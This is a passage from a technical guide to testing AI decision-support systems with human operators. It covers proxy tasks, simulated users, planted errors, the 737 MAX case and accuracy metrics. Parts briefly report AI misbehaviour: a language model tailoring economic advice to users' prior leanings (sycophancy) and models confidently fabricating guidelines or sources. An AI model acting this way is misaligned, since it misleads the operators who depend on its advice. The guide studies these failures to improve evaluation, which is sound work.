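The proxy task gave a misleading comparison of the two designs. People predicted the AI's decisions equally well with either explanation (64%), and 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals. When people made the decision themselves, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients. But when the AI's recommendation was wrong, people answered correctly only 48% of the time with the ingredient lists, compared with 63% with the similar meals. A developer who relied on proxy scores would have missed this difference, and one who relied on preferences in the real task would have chosen the weaker design.

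Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort. People have to study the AI's explanation to predict its decision, but when they make the decision themselves, they can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. Participants in the proxy experiment found the ingredient lists more demanding, so people making the real decisions may have been especially inclined to skip them. When the researchers asked 11 other people to make the real decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy experiment. Thinking aloud may have made them study explanations they would otherwise have skimmed.

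These tasks were short and had little at stake, and the 11 people were mainly graduate students. The researchers also recruited and paid people separately for the two online experiments, so differences between the groups may have contributed. However, the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

Both experiments used simple web pages, so their physical fidelity was equally low, and the important difference was what people had to do. An inexpensive early test can therefore be useful if participants make the same kind of decision they make at work and are just as free to ignore the AI. Having operators explain their reasoning aloud is still a good way to find confusing features, but evaluators should do this in separate sessions from those that measure performance.

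### Live, recorded and scripted AI

Evaluators can run the real model during the test, replay outputs that they recorded from it earlier, or write the advice themselves.

| Source of advice | What evaluators control | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Live model | The model's version and settings | Identical advice for every operator; a guaranteed number of errors |
| Recorded outputs | Which real outputs everyone sees | The model's response to what this operator does or asks |
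| Scripted advice | The content, timing and number of errors | Evidence of how often the real model is wrong, and in what way |

The food experiments used scripted advice, so everyone saw the AI's errors at the same six positions in the sequence, three for each kind of explanation. This made the comparison fair. Scripted advice is useful for studying how people respond to right and wrong advice, but not for measuring how well they will perform with a particular product, because the evaluator has chosen how often the advice is right.

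Recorded outputs suit a model that gives one fixed answer per case, such as one that marks the same suspicious areas on an X-ray whoever is looking. Much of the research on reliance has used AI of this kind. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that when the AI gives a single label, researchers can simply record whether a person accepts or rejects it. Recordings work less well in a simulated plant, because the advice no longer fits the situation once an operator opens a different valve from the one in the recorded run.

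Scripted answers are least suitable for a language model that operators can question. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people said which way they were leaning on various economic choices, consulted a language model and then decided. The model framed its advice in a way that favoured each person's initial leaning. A script that gave everyone the same answer would remove this bias, which may cause over-reliance, from the simulation.

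The user can also affect whether the advice is right. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios that doctors had written, such as a student who develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever sources they normally would at home.

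When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 91% to 99% of cases. In conversation with participants, they did so in only 66% to 73%. The participants' final answers included a relevant condition less than 35% of the time, a lower rate than the control group's. People chose the right level of care about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between those who used a model and those who did not.

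The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, participants began by giving the model only part of the necessary information. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking out the right ones. In an extreme case, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and told the other, who had also mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, to seek emergency care.

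If the evaluators had recorded only the models' answers to the complete scenarios, they would have missed the first loss. For a chatbot, even the accuracy of the advice (*p* in the formula for joint accuracy) depends partly on what the operator types, so a standalone test cannot measure it. The models were from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users will do better with them.

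The researchers ran the models live and had to replace 98 participants because models failed to respond in time. Evaluators who use a live model should keep the same version and settings throughout, save every conversation and have experts judge the advice afterwards. They can then tell cases where the model gave bad advice from cases where the operator rejected good advice. If the live model makes too few errors to study, evaluators can add separate runs with scripted errors.

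### Choosing the operators

The best participants are the people who will use the system, whether or not they are experts. Bean and colleagues needed ordinary adults, because doctors would have known which symptoms to report, making the models seem more helpful than they are. Goetz needed pilots qualified on the right type of aircraft, and the 11 who took part had flown it for an average of 3,448 hours.

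Such people are often expensive or unavailable, which makes substitutes tempting. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, provide some evidence of how much a substitution can matter by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were all 25 or younger and had attended university, to make them more like the cadets.

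Each person had seven or ten seconds to look at a picture of an aircraft and decide from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most trials, a recommendation then appeared, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and the person could change their answer. The recommendations were scripted and randomly right or wrong.

In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those figures include trials where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, adjusted for differences such as sex and practice scores. The two groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. This measure is rough because it counts any failure to switch as a rejection, even if the person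 was just confident in their first answer.

An evaluator who tested young members of the public instead of cadets would therefore have seen about twice as much over-reliance but the same amount of under-reliance, so no single correction could convert one group's results into the other's.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military and AI education made them less prone to over-reliance. The comparison cannot establish this, because the education was not randomly assigned. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task to begin with, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft compared with 52% for the public, so they needed less advice. The adjusted figures account for practice scores and sex, but not for survey year, country or motivation.

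The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further than the evidence. In the article, Horowitz cautions that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Cadets may be as poor a substitute for serving officers as members of the public are for cadets.

The Turin experiment raises the same problem with trainees. Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and a few were university staff. They understood the chemistry, but most had no routine for running a plant. Some misread the names of alarms, and others abandoned the recommended actions because they could not tell whether these were working. An experienced operator might make neither mistake, or might make different ones out of habits learned on an older system. Trainees are useful for finding confusing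 features, and they are the right participants if new staff will use the product, but their results are weak evidence about experienced crews.

Members of the design team are most useful in rehearsals, where they can find broken controls and missing data before the operators arrive. They should not count as participants, because they know where the AI tends to fail.

Volunteers from the right profession may be keener than their colleagues and, as Goetz notes, more tolerant of errors and inconvenience. At West Point, 45% of the invited cadets completed the survey, for a tiny bonus on their course grade. Evaluators must let people refuse, but they can reduce the problem by inviting whole shifts, arranging cover for their normal duties and recording how those who decline differ from those who accept.

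### Briefing and training before the test

The West Point experiment also varied what people read about the adviser beforehand. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials after reading that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, but in only 4.6% after reading that the testing and training were still in progress. For the public, the figures were nearly identical (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement, since a well-tested system deserves more trust. But the description in this experiment had nothing to do with the adviser's accuracy, so an overconfident sales presentation could influence cadets in the same way.

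*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites earlier studies in which information about a system's accuracy could increase people's reliance on it, and others in which expressions of uncertainty reduced that reliance.

Operators in a test should therefore receive the same briefing and training that users will receive after release. The Turin participants had one hour of training. Afterwards, some forgot to acknowledge critical alarms, and some skipped crucial steps while using the AI. Many preferred the written procedures, and a few turned to the AI only when short of time. A test after one hour of training may make the system look worse than it will be in use if the company plans a week of training, or better if it plans a twenty-minute video.

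Practice also helps separate problems with the AI from unfamiliarity with the simulator. For example, operators can complete a routine task without help before the measured runs begin. The practice cases should contain a realistic mix of right and wrong advice, because operators who saw only correct advice would learn to trust the system too much.

### Replacing people with simulated users

Since operators are scarce, some researchers propose simulating them with AI. A simulated operator can work through thousands of scenarios overnight, and hospitals don't have to release nurses from their shifts. The value of these tests depends on whether simulated operators make the same mistakes as real ones.

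Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, in 300 conversations with the same three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with less than 35% for real participants using the models. The simulated patients also chose the right level of care more often than real participants did (57.3% of cases).

The simulation was also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult, so subtracting a constant would not correct its exaggeration. For choosing the level of care, a scenario that was 10 percentage points easier for simulated patients was only about 2 to 3 points easier for real ones. For naming conditions, the difficulty for simulated patients was unrelated to the difficulty for real ones. These estimates are uncertain because there were only ten scenarios. The simulated patients were also far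 too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never.

GPT-4o is old, and this experiment used one fairly simple set of instructions for the patient, but more recent work has found similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 real people, who gave an AI agent tasks to carry out. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which draws on participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones.

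Simulated operators that cooperate too much are a particular problem for testing decision support. If they read every message and describe every symptom clearly, they will not reproduce the lapses the test is meant to find.

The best evidence for simulated users comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which uses 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. Simulated users with detailed profiles, including background and writing style, rated AI assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. This could help a developer compare early versions of a product, but it does not show that simulated users can replace operators in a final test. An acceptance criterion might require operators to catch a certain share of dangerous errors, and simulated users who rank two designs correctly could still catch twice as many errors as people do. The ratings also concern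 the quality of assistance, and people can rate an assistant highly when they have missed its mistakes.

Some simulations replace the operator with a program that does not use a language model. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) presents a dashboard on which psychologists could review an AI's assessment of depression and post-traumatic stress. No psychologists took part in the evaluation. Instead, a program made 480,000 simulated decisions based on 276 recorded clinical interviews, each time accepting the AI's assessment, changing it or deferring the decision. The researchers report that adding a confirmation step when the user disagrees with the AI raised acceptance by about 23 percentage points.

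This result follows from a rule in the program. The program chooses each action at random according to set probabilities. With the confirmation step, the rule changes an override of the AI to an acceptance if the program had given that override a low enough probability. The 23 points measure how often the rule took effect, not what psychologists would do. The reported decision times are not evidence about psychologists either. Ninety-five per cent were below about 139 milliseconds, which is far too fast for a person to read the evidence.

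The simulation is more useful for checking equipment. Because the program presses the same buttons a user would, it can reveal faults in the dashboard and the records before clinicians arrive. Researchers can also see which assumptions about behaviour make the most difference, and so what to measure first in people. Cenacchi and colleagues recommend running a small pilot with clinicians next, adjusting the simulation to match how they behave, and repeating the analysis before wider use. They call simulation a "staging ground" for human studies and say it should not replace them.

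Goetz reached a similar conclusion after comparing the 11 pilots with a language model that operated the same cockpit app. The model found four problems that the pilots missed, and four of the pilots found problems that the model missed. Both encountered an input field that mishandled invalid entries. Their workload results differed much more. The model's frustration score, which Goetz calculated from the log of its actions, was about seven points higher than the pilots' average of 1.5, perhaps partly because the model had trouble operating the app. A developer could reasonably use such a model to look for software faults before inviting pilots, but would still need to test the app with pilots to learn how demanding it is to use.

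## Choosing scenarios and planting errors in the AI's advice

A test can cover only a few of the situations that operators will meet at work. *Lessons Learned from Performing a Human Factors Engineering Validation* (Braarud, Svengren and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of new turbine controls for a US nuclear plant. Four operators spent about two days in the simulator and worked through 11 scenarios, but the controls would be used for years of start-ups, valve tests and faults. Choosing scenarios is harder with an AI adviser, because evaluators also have to decide when, how and how often its advice should be wrong.

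### Sampling the range of situations

O'Hara and colleagues list conditions that can change performance, which evaluators can combine so that their scenarios cover the range. One is the state of the plant, which ranges from an ordinary start-up to an accident and includes failures of the control room's own displays. Another is the task, which may be following a written procedure or working out what to do when the evidence conflicts, as when a steam generator tube bursts and the radiation monitors that should reveal it have also failed. Others make any task harder, such as fatigue on a night shift or a sudden rush of work after a quiet spell.

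O'Hara and colleagues also want scenarios that invite a particular mistake. When a rare fault looks much like a common one on the displays, operators may, out of habit, respond as if it were the common one. This matters even more with an AI adviser, because a model whose training data contained mostly the common fault may make the same mistake and so reinforce the operator's error.

A single scenario can cover several influences at once, so evaluators need fewer scenarios. Suppose evaluators are testing an AI that recommends drug doses and choose four influences with three levels each: the patient's condition (stable, deteriorating, or two problems at once), the workload (light, steady or heavy), the time (start, middle or end of a shift) and the advice (right, wrong or missing). There are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen scenarios can include every pair of levels, such as wrong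 advice under a heavy workload. Nine scenarios cannot include every set of three levels, and might omit wrong advice about a deteriorating patient at the end of a shift, so evaluators need to add the most dangerous missing combinations by hand.

A 1992 American standard cited by O'Hara and colleagues warns that test designers who pick scenarios purely by judgement tend to favour those that are easy to run, involve components they find interesting or are likely to end well. In the turbine test, a Norwegian research institute with no part in the design drafted the scenarios. Experts from the utility and the project then corrected them, but the institute had the final say. The team also tried to avoid repeating scenarios from the design work and the operators' training, which was difficult because the turbine controls were a small system and the simulator could reproduce only a limited number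 of malfunctions.

Each scenario then needs a script. O'Hara and colleagues want it to specify the starting state, what triggers each event, what people outside the room will tell the crew and when the run ends. For an AI adviser, the script should also state the correct advice at each point and why it is correct. Otherwise, evaluators may argue after the test about whether an operator was right to reject the AI's advice.

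### Turning hazards into test cases

A broad sample can still miss the rare situations in which a mistake would do the most harm. Hazard analysis finds these by starting from the harm and working back to the decisions that could cause it. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to the AI Clinician, an experimental system for treating sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. The system learned from the records of past intensive-care patients to suggest doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

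Experts do not agree on the ideal doses, so the researchers had no correct answer to compare the AI's suggestions with. Instead, they used expert opinion and earlier studies to define four plainly dangerous decisions, covering too little and too much of each treatment, and looked for them in a database of 984,269 treatment decision points. Pressures in the table are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

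| Hazardous decision | Patients for whom it is hazardous | Share of all decision points | How often clinicians made it for these patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Mean blood pressure below 55 | 2.9% | 53.7% |
| Maximum dose of vasopressor | Mean blood pressure above 95 | 12.1% | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Mean blood pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | Under 0.1% | 53.8% |
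| Maximum dose of fluid (over 240 mL an hour) | Mean blood pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | 1% | 37.4% |

The AI recommended fewer hazardous decisions than clinicians had made in three of the four situations. In the fourth, giving no fluid to patients with low pressure on both measures, the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained the AI with a penalty for each hazardous decision. The new version recommended a hazardous decision at 1.9% of decision points, compared with about 2.2% for the clinicians.

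No clinician used the AI in this study, so it does not show whether clinicians would catch the hazardous recommendations that remained. A human-in-the-loop test should include patients with low pressure on both measures. Only 661 decision points involved such patients, so a random sample of 1,000 decision points would contain fewer than one on average, and evaluators have to add them deliberately.

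For a fair test of a hazard, the patient's blood pressure should be well inside the dangerous range, because there is no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure. The scenario must also rule out any good reason for the unsafe treatment. Festor and colleagues suspect that clinicians made some of the "unsafe" decisions on purpose. For example, a patient with bleeding around the brain may need unusually high blood pressure. If the patient's record leaves that possibility open, a doctor who accepts the AI's advice may be right.

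The study also suggests how to make a case tempting. Clinicians were more likely to give large amounts of fluid to overloaded patients when urine output was low, a common reason for giving fluid even though it may do harm. They more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who otherwise seemed less ill. Recommending more fluid for an overloaded patient who is passing little urine would therefore be a harder test than recommending it for a patient with no apparent need for it.

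Each hazardous case should have a counterpart in which similar advice is correct. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests must measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. A doctor who rejected every high dose of vasopressor would catch every overdose but undertreat the patient with bleeding around the brain.

Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the available data limited their choice of hazards, which may seem arbitrary. They name other hazards that a finished product would have to handle, such as giving fluid to patients with heart failure. A hazard list therefore works best alongside a broad sample of situations, which may expose dangers missing from the list.

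### What kinds of error to plant

A planted error is wrong AI advice that evaluators deliberately put into a scenario. Operators need different information and habits to catch different kinds of error, so doing well on one kind is weak evidence that they will catch the others.

**Blatant errors**, such as a dose ten times too high, test whether operators read the advice before accepting it. They can also make operators rely too little on the AI afterwards. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests this may be because people expect automation to be flawless. A scenario with a blatant error should therefore continue long enough to show whether the operator then rejects good advice.

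**Plausible errors** are advice that would be right in a slightly different case, such as recommending a standard dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing. Operators can catch them only by knowing or checking something the AI missed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI got 76 of them wrong, and people who saw its outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

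Plausible errors are more persuasive when a second system repeats them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AIs. When teams had started with the right answer, AI advice misled them in only 1.7% of cases, but in more than 10% when AIs agreed on a wrong answer. If a ward uses two AI tools that draw on the same patient record, evaluators should plant the same error in both.

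**Missing advice** leaves the operator with nothing to question. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong directions from an automated system, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites evidence that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. The scenario must contain other signs of trouble, or even an attentive operator could not notice the omission. Evaluators should also run a version in which the AI is visibly out of service, since operators who know they have no help may watch the patient more closely.

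**Late advice** was right when the AI received its data but is wrong by the time the operator reads it. For example, the AI might recommend more vasopressor based on a blood pressure reading taken before the last dose took effect. Testing this requires a patient whose condition changes during the scenario, because old advice about an unchanging patient would still be correct. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that people monitor AI less well when the relevant cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. A useful test would compare a screen that shows the age of the data with one that does not.

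**Right advice with a wrong reason** is easy to overlook, because accepting it leads to the correct decision. The AI might recommend a suitable dose but justify it with another patient's laboratory result. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, right or wrong. To test whether operators notice a bad reason, the scenario needs a second step in which the reason matters, for example one where the AI uses the same laboratory result to recommend a harmful drug.

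**Confident fabrication** is a particular problem with language models, which can invent a guideline or a test result to support their advice. Other machine-learning systems can also be confidently wrong. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable model may keep making confident predictions when it meets an unfamiliar case, and that a busy clinician may not question them. A fabricated source adds to the problem because it can make checking seem unnecessary. The replica must therefore include the real guidelines and patient records, so that operators can look for the source and find that it does not exist. They may also ask the model about the source, and it may apologise or invent further details. Evaluators who script the fabrication need to script these replies too, preferably from real conversations in which the model made something up.

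### The Boeing 737 MAX

Planting an error also means reproducing the other effects of its cause. Boeing did not do this when it assessed how pilots would respond to a failure of MCAS, an automatic flight-control function on the 737 MAX. MCAS moved the aircraft's controls itself, so it was not a decision-support system, but the same mistake is just as easy to make when testing an AI adviser.

MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, false sensor readings activated MCAS on two 737 MAX aircraft shortly after take-off. Both crashed, killing all 189 people on the Lion Air flight and all 157 on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

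The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both investigations, examined how Boeing had assessed the danger beforehand. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing tested pilots in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser, part of the tail, as MCAS would. The pilots saw a control wheel turn, felt the control column become heavier and noticed the nose dropping. Boeing did not simulate the failed sensor because it wanted to study how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause.

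In a real flight, the same false reading also made the control column vibrate (the "stick shaker" warning) and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots in the air therefore had to make sense of several warnings at once, rather than the one fairly clear problem presented in the simulator.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, correct it immediately and follow a memorised procedure. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, allowed such assumptions. On this basis, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

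Three crews faced the failure, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The captain of the first, a Lion Air crew, switched off the electric controls for the stabiliser, switched them back on, saw the problem return and switched them off again. That crew worked through three checklists and landed safely. The next crew to fly the same aircraft countered more than 20 nose-down movements over six minutes before losing control. The Ethiopian crew appears to have switched the electric controls off but later switched them back on while struggling to keep the nose up.

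The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots' responses. It made seven recommendations to the FAA, which can be grouped as follows:

- Boeing and the manufacturers of other transport aircraft should consider all possible cockpit alerts when they assume that pilots will respond correctly, and improve designs, procedures or training where needed. The FAA should also alert foreign regulators to the problem.
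- The FAA should develop sound methods for checking assumptions about pilots' responses, then build them into its certification rules.
- The FAA should set standards for systems that help pilots identify the most urgent action when several alerts appear, then require aircraft to have them.

HeraldNet's coverage of the recommendations includes a suggestion to test with regular airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots. The NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports. A fuller simulation might not have prevented the crashes, but it would have given Boeing a chance to see pilots struggle with the alerts before the plane carried passengers.

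The safest approach is to simulate the fault that causes the bad advice, along with its other effects. Suppose a faulty blood pressure sensor reads too low, and the AI recommends more vasopressor. On a real ward, the bedside monitor would show the same false reading and sound an alarm, which would seem to confirm the advice. If evaluators script only the bad recommendation, the monitor will show the true pressure and contradict the AI, making the error much easier to catch than on a real ward.

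### How often errors should occur

Six of the nine scenarios in the dosing example include wrong or missing advice. This is an efficient way to study errors, but it is unlike ordinary work. The retrained AI Clinician, for example, recommended one of its four hazardous decisions at only about one decision point in 50. Operators who see errors in two-thirds of cases soon learn to look for them.

The clearest evidence of how much frequency matters comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists at a US hospital where about 0.3% of screening cases showed cancer. With the radiologists' consent, the researchers added 100 test cases to the normal workload over nine months, under fictitious names. Half of the test cases showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that the overall rate rose only to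 about 1%. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a test case. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work but 12% of the same cancers in the session. They raised more false alarms in the session (27% of healthy cases compared with 20%), though this difference was not statistically significant. Seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work were found by all six radiologists in the session.

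The researchers could not change the frequency of cancer without also moving the radiologists from the clinic to an experiment, so frequency may not explain the whole difference. This limitation matters less for someone planning a simulator test, because both influences are also present in a simulator and both could make the results look too good.

Laboratory experiments that change only the frequency show the same effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many targets when these appeared in 1% of bags instead of 50%. The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempted remedies, including slowing people's responses and having them work in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased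 false alarms.

Research on automation suggests a problem similar to the one in searches for tumours or weapons, although checking advice is a different task. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more of a system's failures when it was less reliable. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (2009) combined 35 studies in realistic flight simulators and found that pilots missed a rare event, such as an obstruction on the runway, much more often when they were not expecting it.

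Planting errors as rarely as they will occur in service quickly becomes impractical as the AI gets more accurate. If the AI gives advice every ten minutes and is wrong once in 50 times, an operator will encounter an error about once every eight hours. If it is wrong once in 1,000 times, the average wait is about 167 hours, or four working weeks. Evaluators therefore have to plant errors more often and find other ways to reduce the effect of the higher error rate on operators.

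O'Hara and colleagues describe a study of alarms in which crews spent about four hours bringing a turbine up to power, and nothing went wrong until after the second hour. They also recommend including some scenarios without a fault, so that crews cannot assume every run contains one. Braarud and colleagues instead skipped the uneventful parts of a start-up to concentrate on the tasks that the new controls affected. Short scenarios are a sensible way to find problems with a screen or procedure, because observers see more of the relevant work. They are less suitable for estimating how often operators will catch an error, because they leave out the quiet hours, which are part of the reason people stop checking.

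Each operator can receive correct advice for most of the session and a single error near the end. This is closer to using a reliable system, but it provides only one observation per operator. If 14 of 20 operators catch the error, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. Testing several kinds of error this way requires a separate group of operators for each.

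When operators meet several errors, evaluators should report how many caught the first one separately from the rest, because noticing one error may make operators check more carefully for others. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people working with an AI agent were more likely to catch a hidden defect immediately after a visible failure, but the advantage shrank if the agent did something correctly in between. One participant who had failed a task suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked the next round more thoroughly. Placing good advice between planted errors may therefore restore some of the operators' normal trust, though probably not all of it. With 24 operators and six kinds of error, evaluators can vary the order so that each kind comes first for four operators.

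Early errors may also teach operators what to look for. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search a screen for rare letters and added trials in which a letter was always present. The added trials helped students find the rare letters, but mainly when these were the same kind of letter as in the added trials. If this applies to AI advice, an operator who has already seen two wrong doses will be unusually good at catching a third, but perhaps no better at noticing a missing alert.

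Some workplaces plant targets for their staff to find. Many countries require airport scanners to add images of fake weapons to the scans of passengers' bags, which helps supervisors train and monitor screeners. If a hospital intends to plant errors in its AI's advice after release, the test should include them at the same rate. If it doesn't, planted errors in the test give operators help that they will not have at work.

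Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by copying Evans and colleagues and hiding test cases in real work. A radiology department could add fictitious scans with wrong AI advice to the normal queue and block the resulting reports. This suits work that arrives as files, but a hospital can't put a fictitious patient in an intensive-care bed, and planting bad advice about a real one would be dangerous. For work like intensive care, the best available estimate is probably the rate at which operators catch a first error planted late in a long simulation. That rate may still be too high, because operators know they are being tested even after three hours in which nothing has gone wrong.

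## Measuring the performance of operator and AI together

In a briefing for US defence testers, *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) warn that mission outcomes alone do not reveal a team's vulnerabilities. Evaluators should therefore record the outcome first and then work back to its causes: the decision, how long it took, how the operator used the AI's advice, and what the operator understood and felt.

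O'Hara and colleagues give the example of a reactor whose main water pumps stop. Evaluators judge the outcome by the water level and temperature in the reactor. They also record the flow from the emergency pumps, how long the crew takes to start them, and any mistakes. They use a list of required actions, drawn up beforehand, to find what the crew left out, but they also need a record of everything the crew did, because some errors are actions that nobody thought to list. They time work on the interface, such as searching for a display, separately. Otherwise, if an AI adviser saved three minutes of diagnosis but added two minutes of reading, they would see only a one-minute gain.

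O'Hara and colleagues point out that a response time means little when neither the plant nor the procedures call for immediate action. A very fast acceptance may even be a bad sign, since an operator who accepts a recommended dose within two seconds can hardly have checked it. When the AI fails, it is more useful to measure how long the operator takes to regain control, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) calls "out-of-the-loop recovery time".

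### Expert ratings

A simulator can record how close two aircraft came, but only an expert can judge whether the controller had a good plan. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, provide detailed evidence on how well such ratings work. In their study, from the British air traffic control company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, experts graded AI agents as if they were trainee controllers. No controller used AI in the study, so it is evidence about expert rating, not joint performance.

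The researchers adapted a NATS training course whose content follows UK regulations. Trainees practise on about 30 simulator exercises and then take unseen final exercises. The researchers copied both sets into their own simulator and kept the final exercises hidden until the test. Each agent then handled three 30-minute final exercises. An instructor watched, graded the agent's safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and gave written reasons. A separate assessor read the reports and judged each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

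In January 2025, an agent called Hawk, which follows rules based on interviews with experts, was unsatisfactory in all four skills. Another agent, Falcon, which searches for the best routes, was satisfactory only in coordination. The developers revised Hawk in response to the comments, and by August it was satisfactory in every skill except safety.

Falcon kept aircraft the required distance apart in every exercise, so an automated check of distances alone would have passed it with full marks. It still failed on safety. Trainees learn to give instructions that remain safe even if the weather changes or a pilot responds slowly, and the assessor found several situations in which Falcon had not done so.

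To check how much ratings depended on who gave them, the researchers had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average Spearman correlation between instructors, which compares how two people rank the same runs, was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across a whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Agreement was clearly lower when the researchers repeatedly shuffled the scores at random, so chance does not explain the result. Instructors were about as consistent in rating agents as in rating trainees.

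Agreement above chance is a weak standard, however, and with a correlation of 0.59 two instructors can still disagree considerably about a run. Averaging the ratings of several instructors gives a more reliable score. If 0.59 is close to an ordinary correlation, the standard Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of the average at about 0.81 with three instructors and 0.91 with seven. A test of controllers using AI should therefore have several experts rate each run, ideally from recordings that leave out the AI's panel, so that the experts do not know which controllers had help.

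A strict and a lenient instructor can also agree on rankings but disagree about who should pass. Carvell and colleagues checked for this by comparing each score with the most common score for the same run, and report strong agreement.

### Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

When every case has a known answer, evaluators can count operators' correct decisions separately for cases where the AI's advice was right and cases where it was wrong. The invented example below has 200 yes-or-no cases. It uses the same rates as the earlier calculation of joint accuracy and adds how well operators do without the AI.

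| | Cases | Operators right without AI | Operators right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 180 | 153 (85%) | 171 (95%) |
| AI is wrong | 20 | 17 (85%) | 8 (40%) |
| All cases | 200 | 170 (85%) | 179 (89.5%) |

With the AI's help, overall accuracy rises from 85% to 89.5%, but accuracy on the cases where the AI errs falls from 85% to 40%. The overall figure combines 18 more correct decisions in the first row with nine fewer in the second, so it doesn't show the loss.

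Whether the AI helps on balance depends on how often it is wrong. Let *e* be its error rate. Operators gain 0.10 in accuracy when the AI is right (0.95 − 0.85) and lose 0.45 when it is wrong (0.85 − 0.40), so the overall change is

(1 − *e*) × 0.10 − *e* × 0.45.

At the AI's actual error rate of 10%, this is a gain of 4.5 percentage points. The change is zero when

*e* = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45) ≈ 18%.

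Above this break-even rate, operators would do better without the AI. The rate is most useful for checking particular groups of cases. For example, if the AI is wrong for 25% of patients with kidney failure, it lowers accuracy for them by almost four percentage points, even though it raises accuracy overall.

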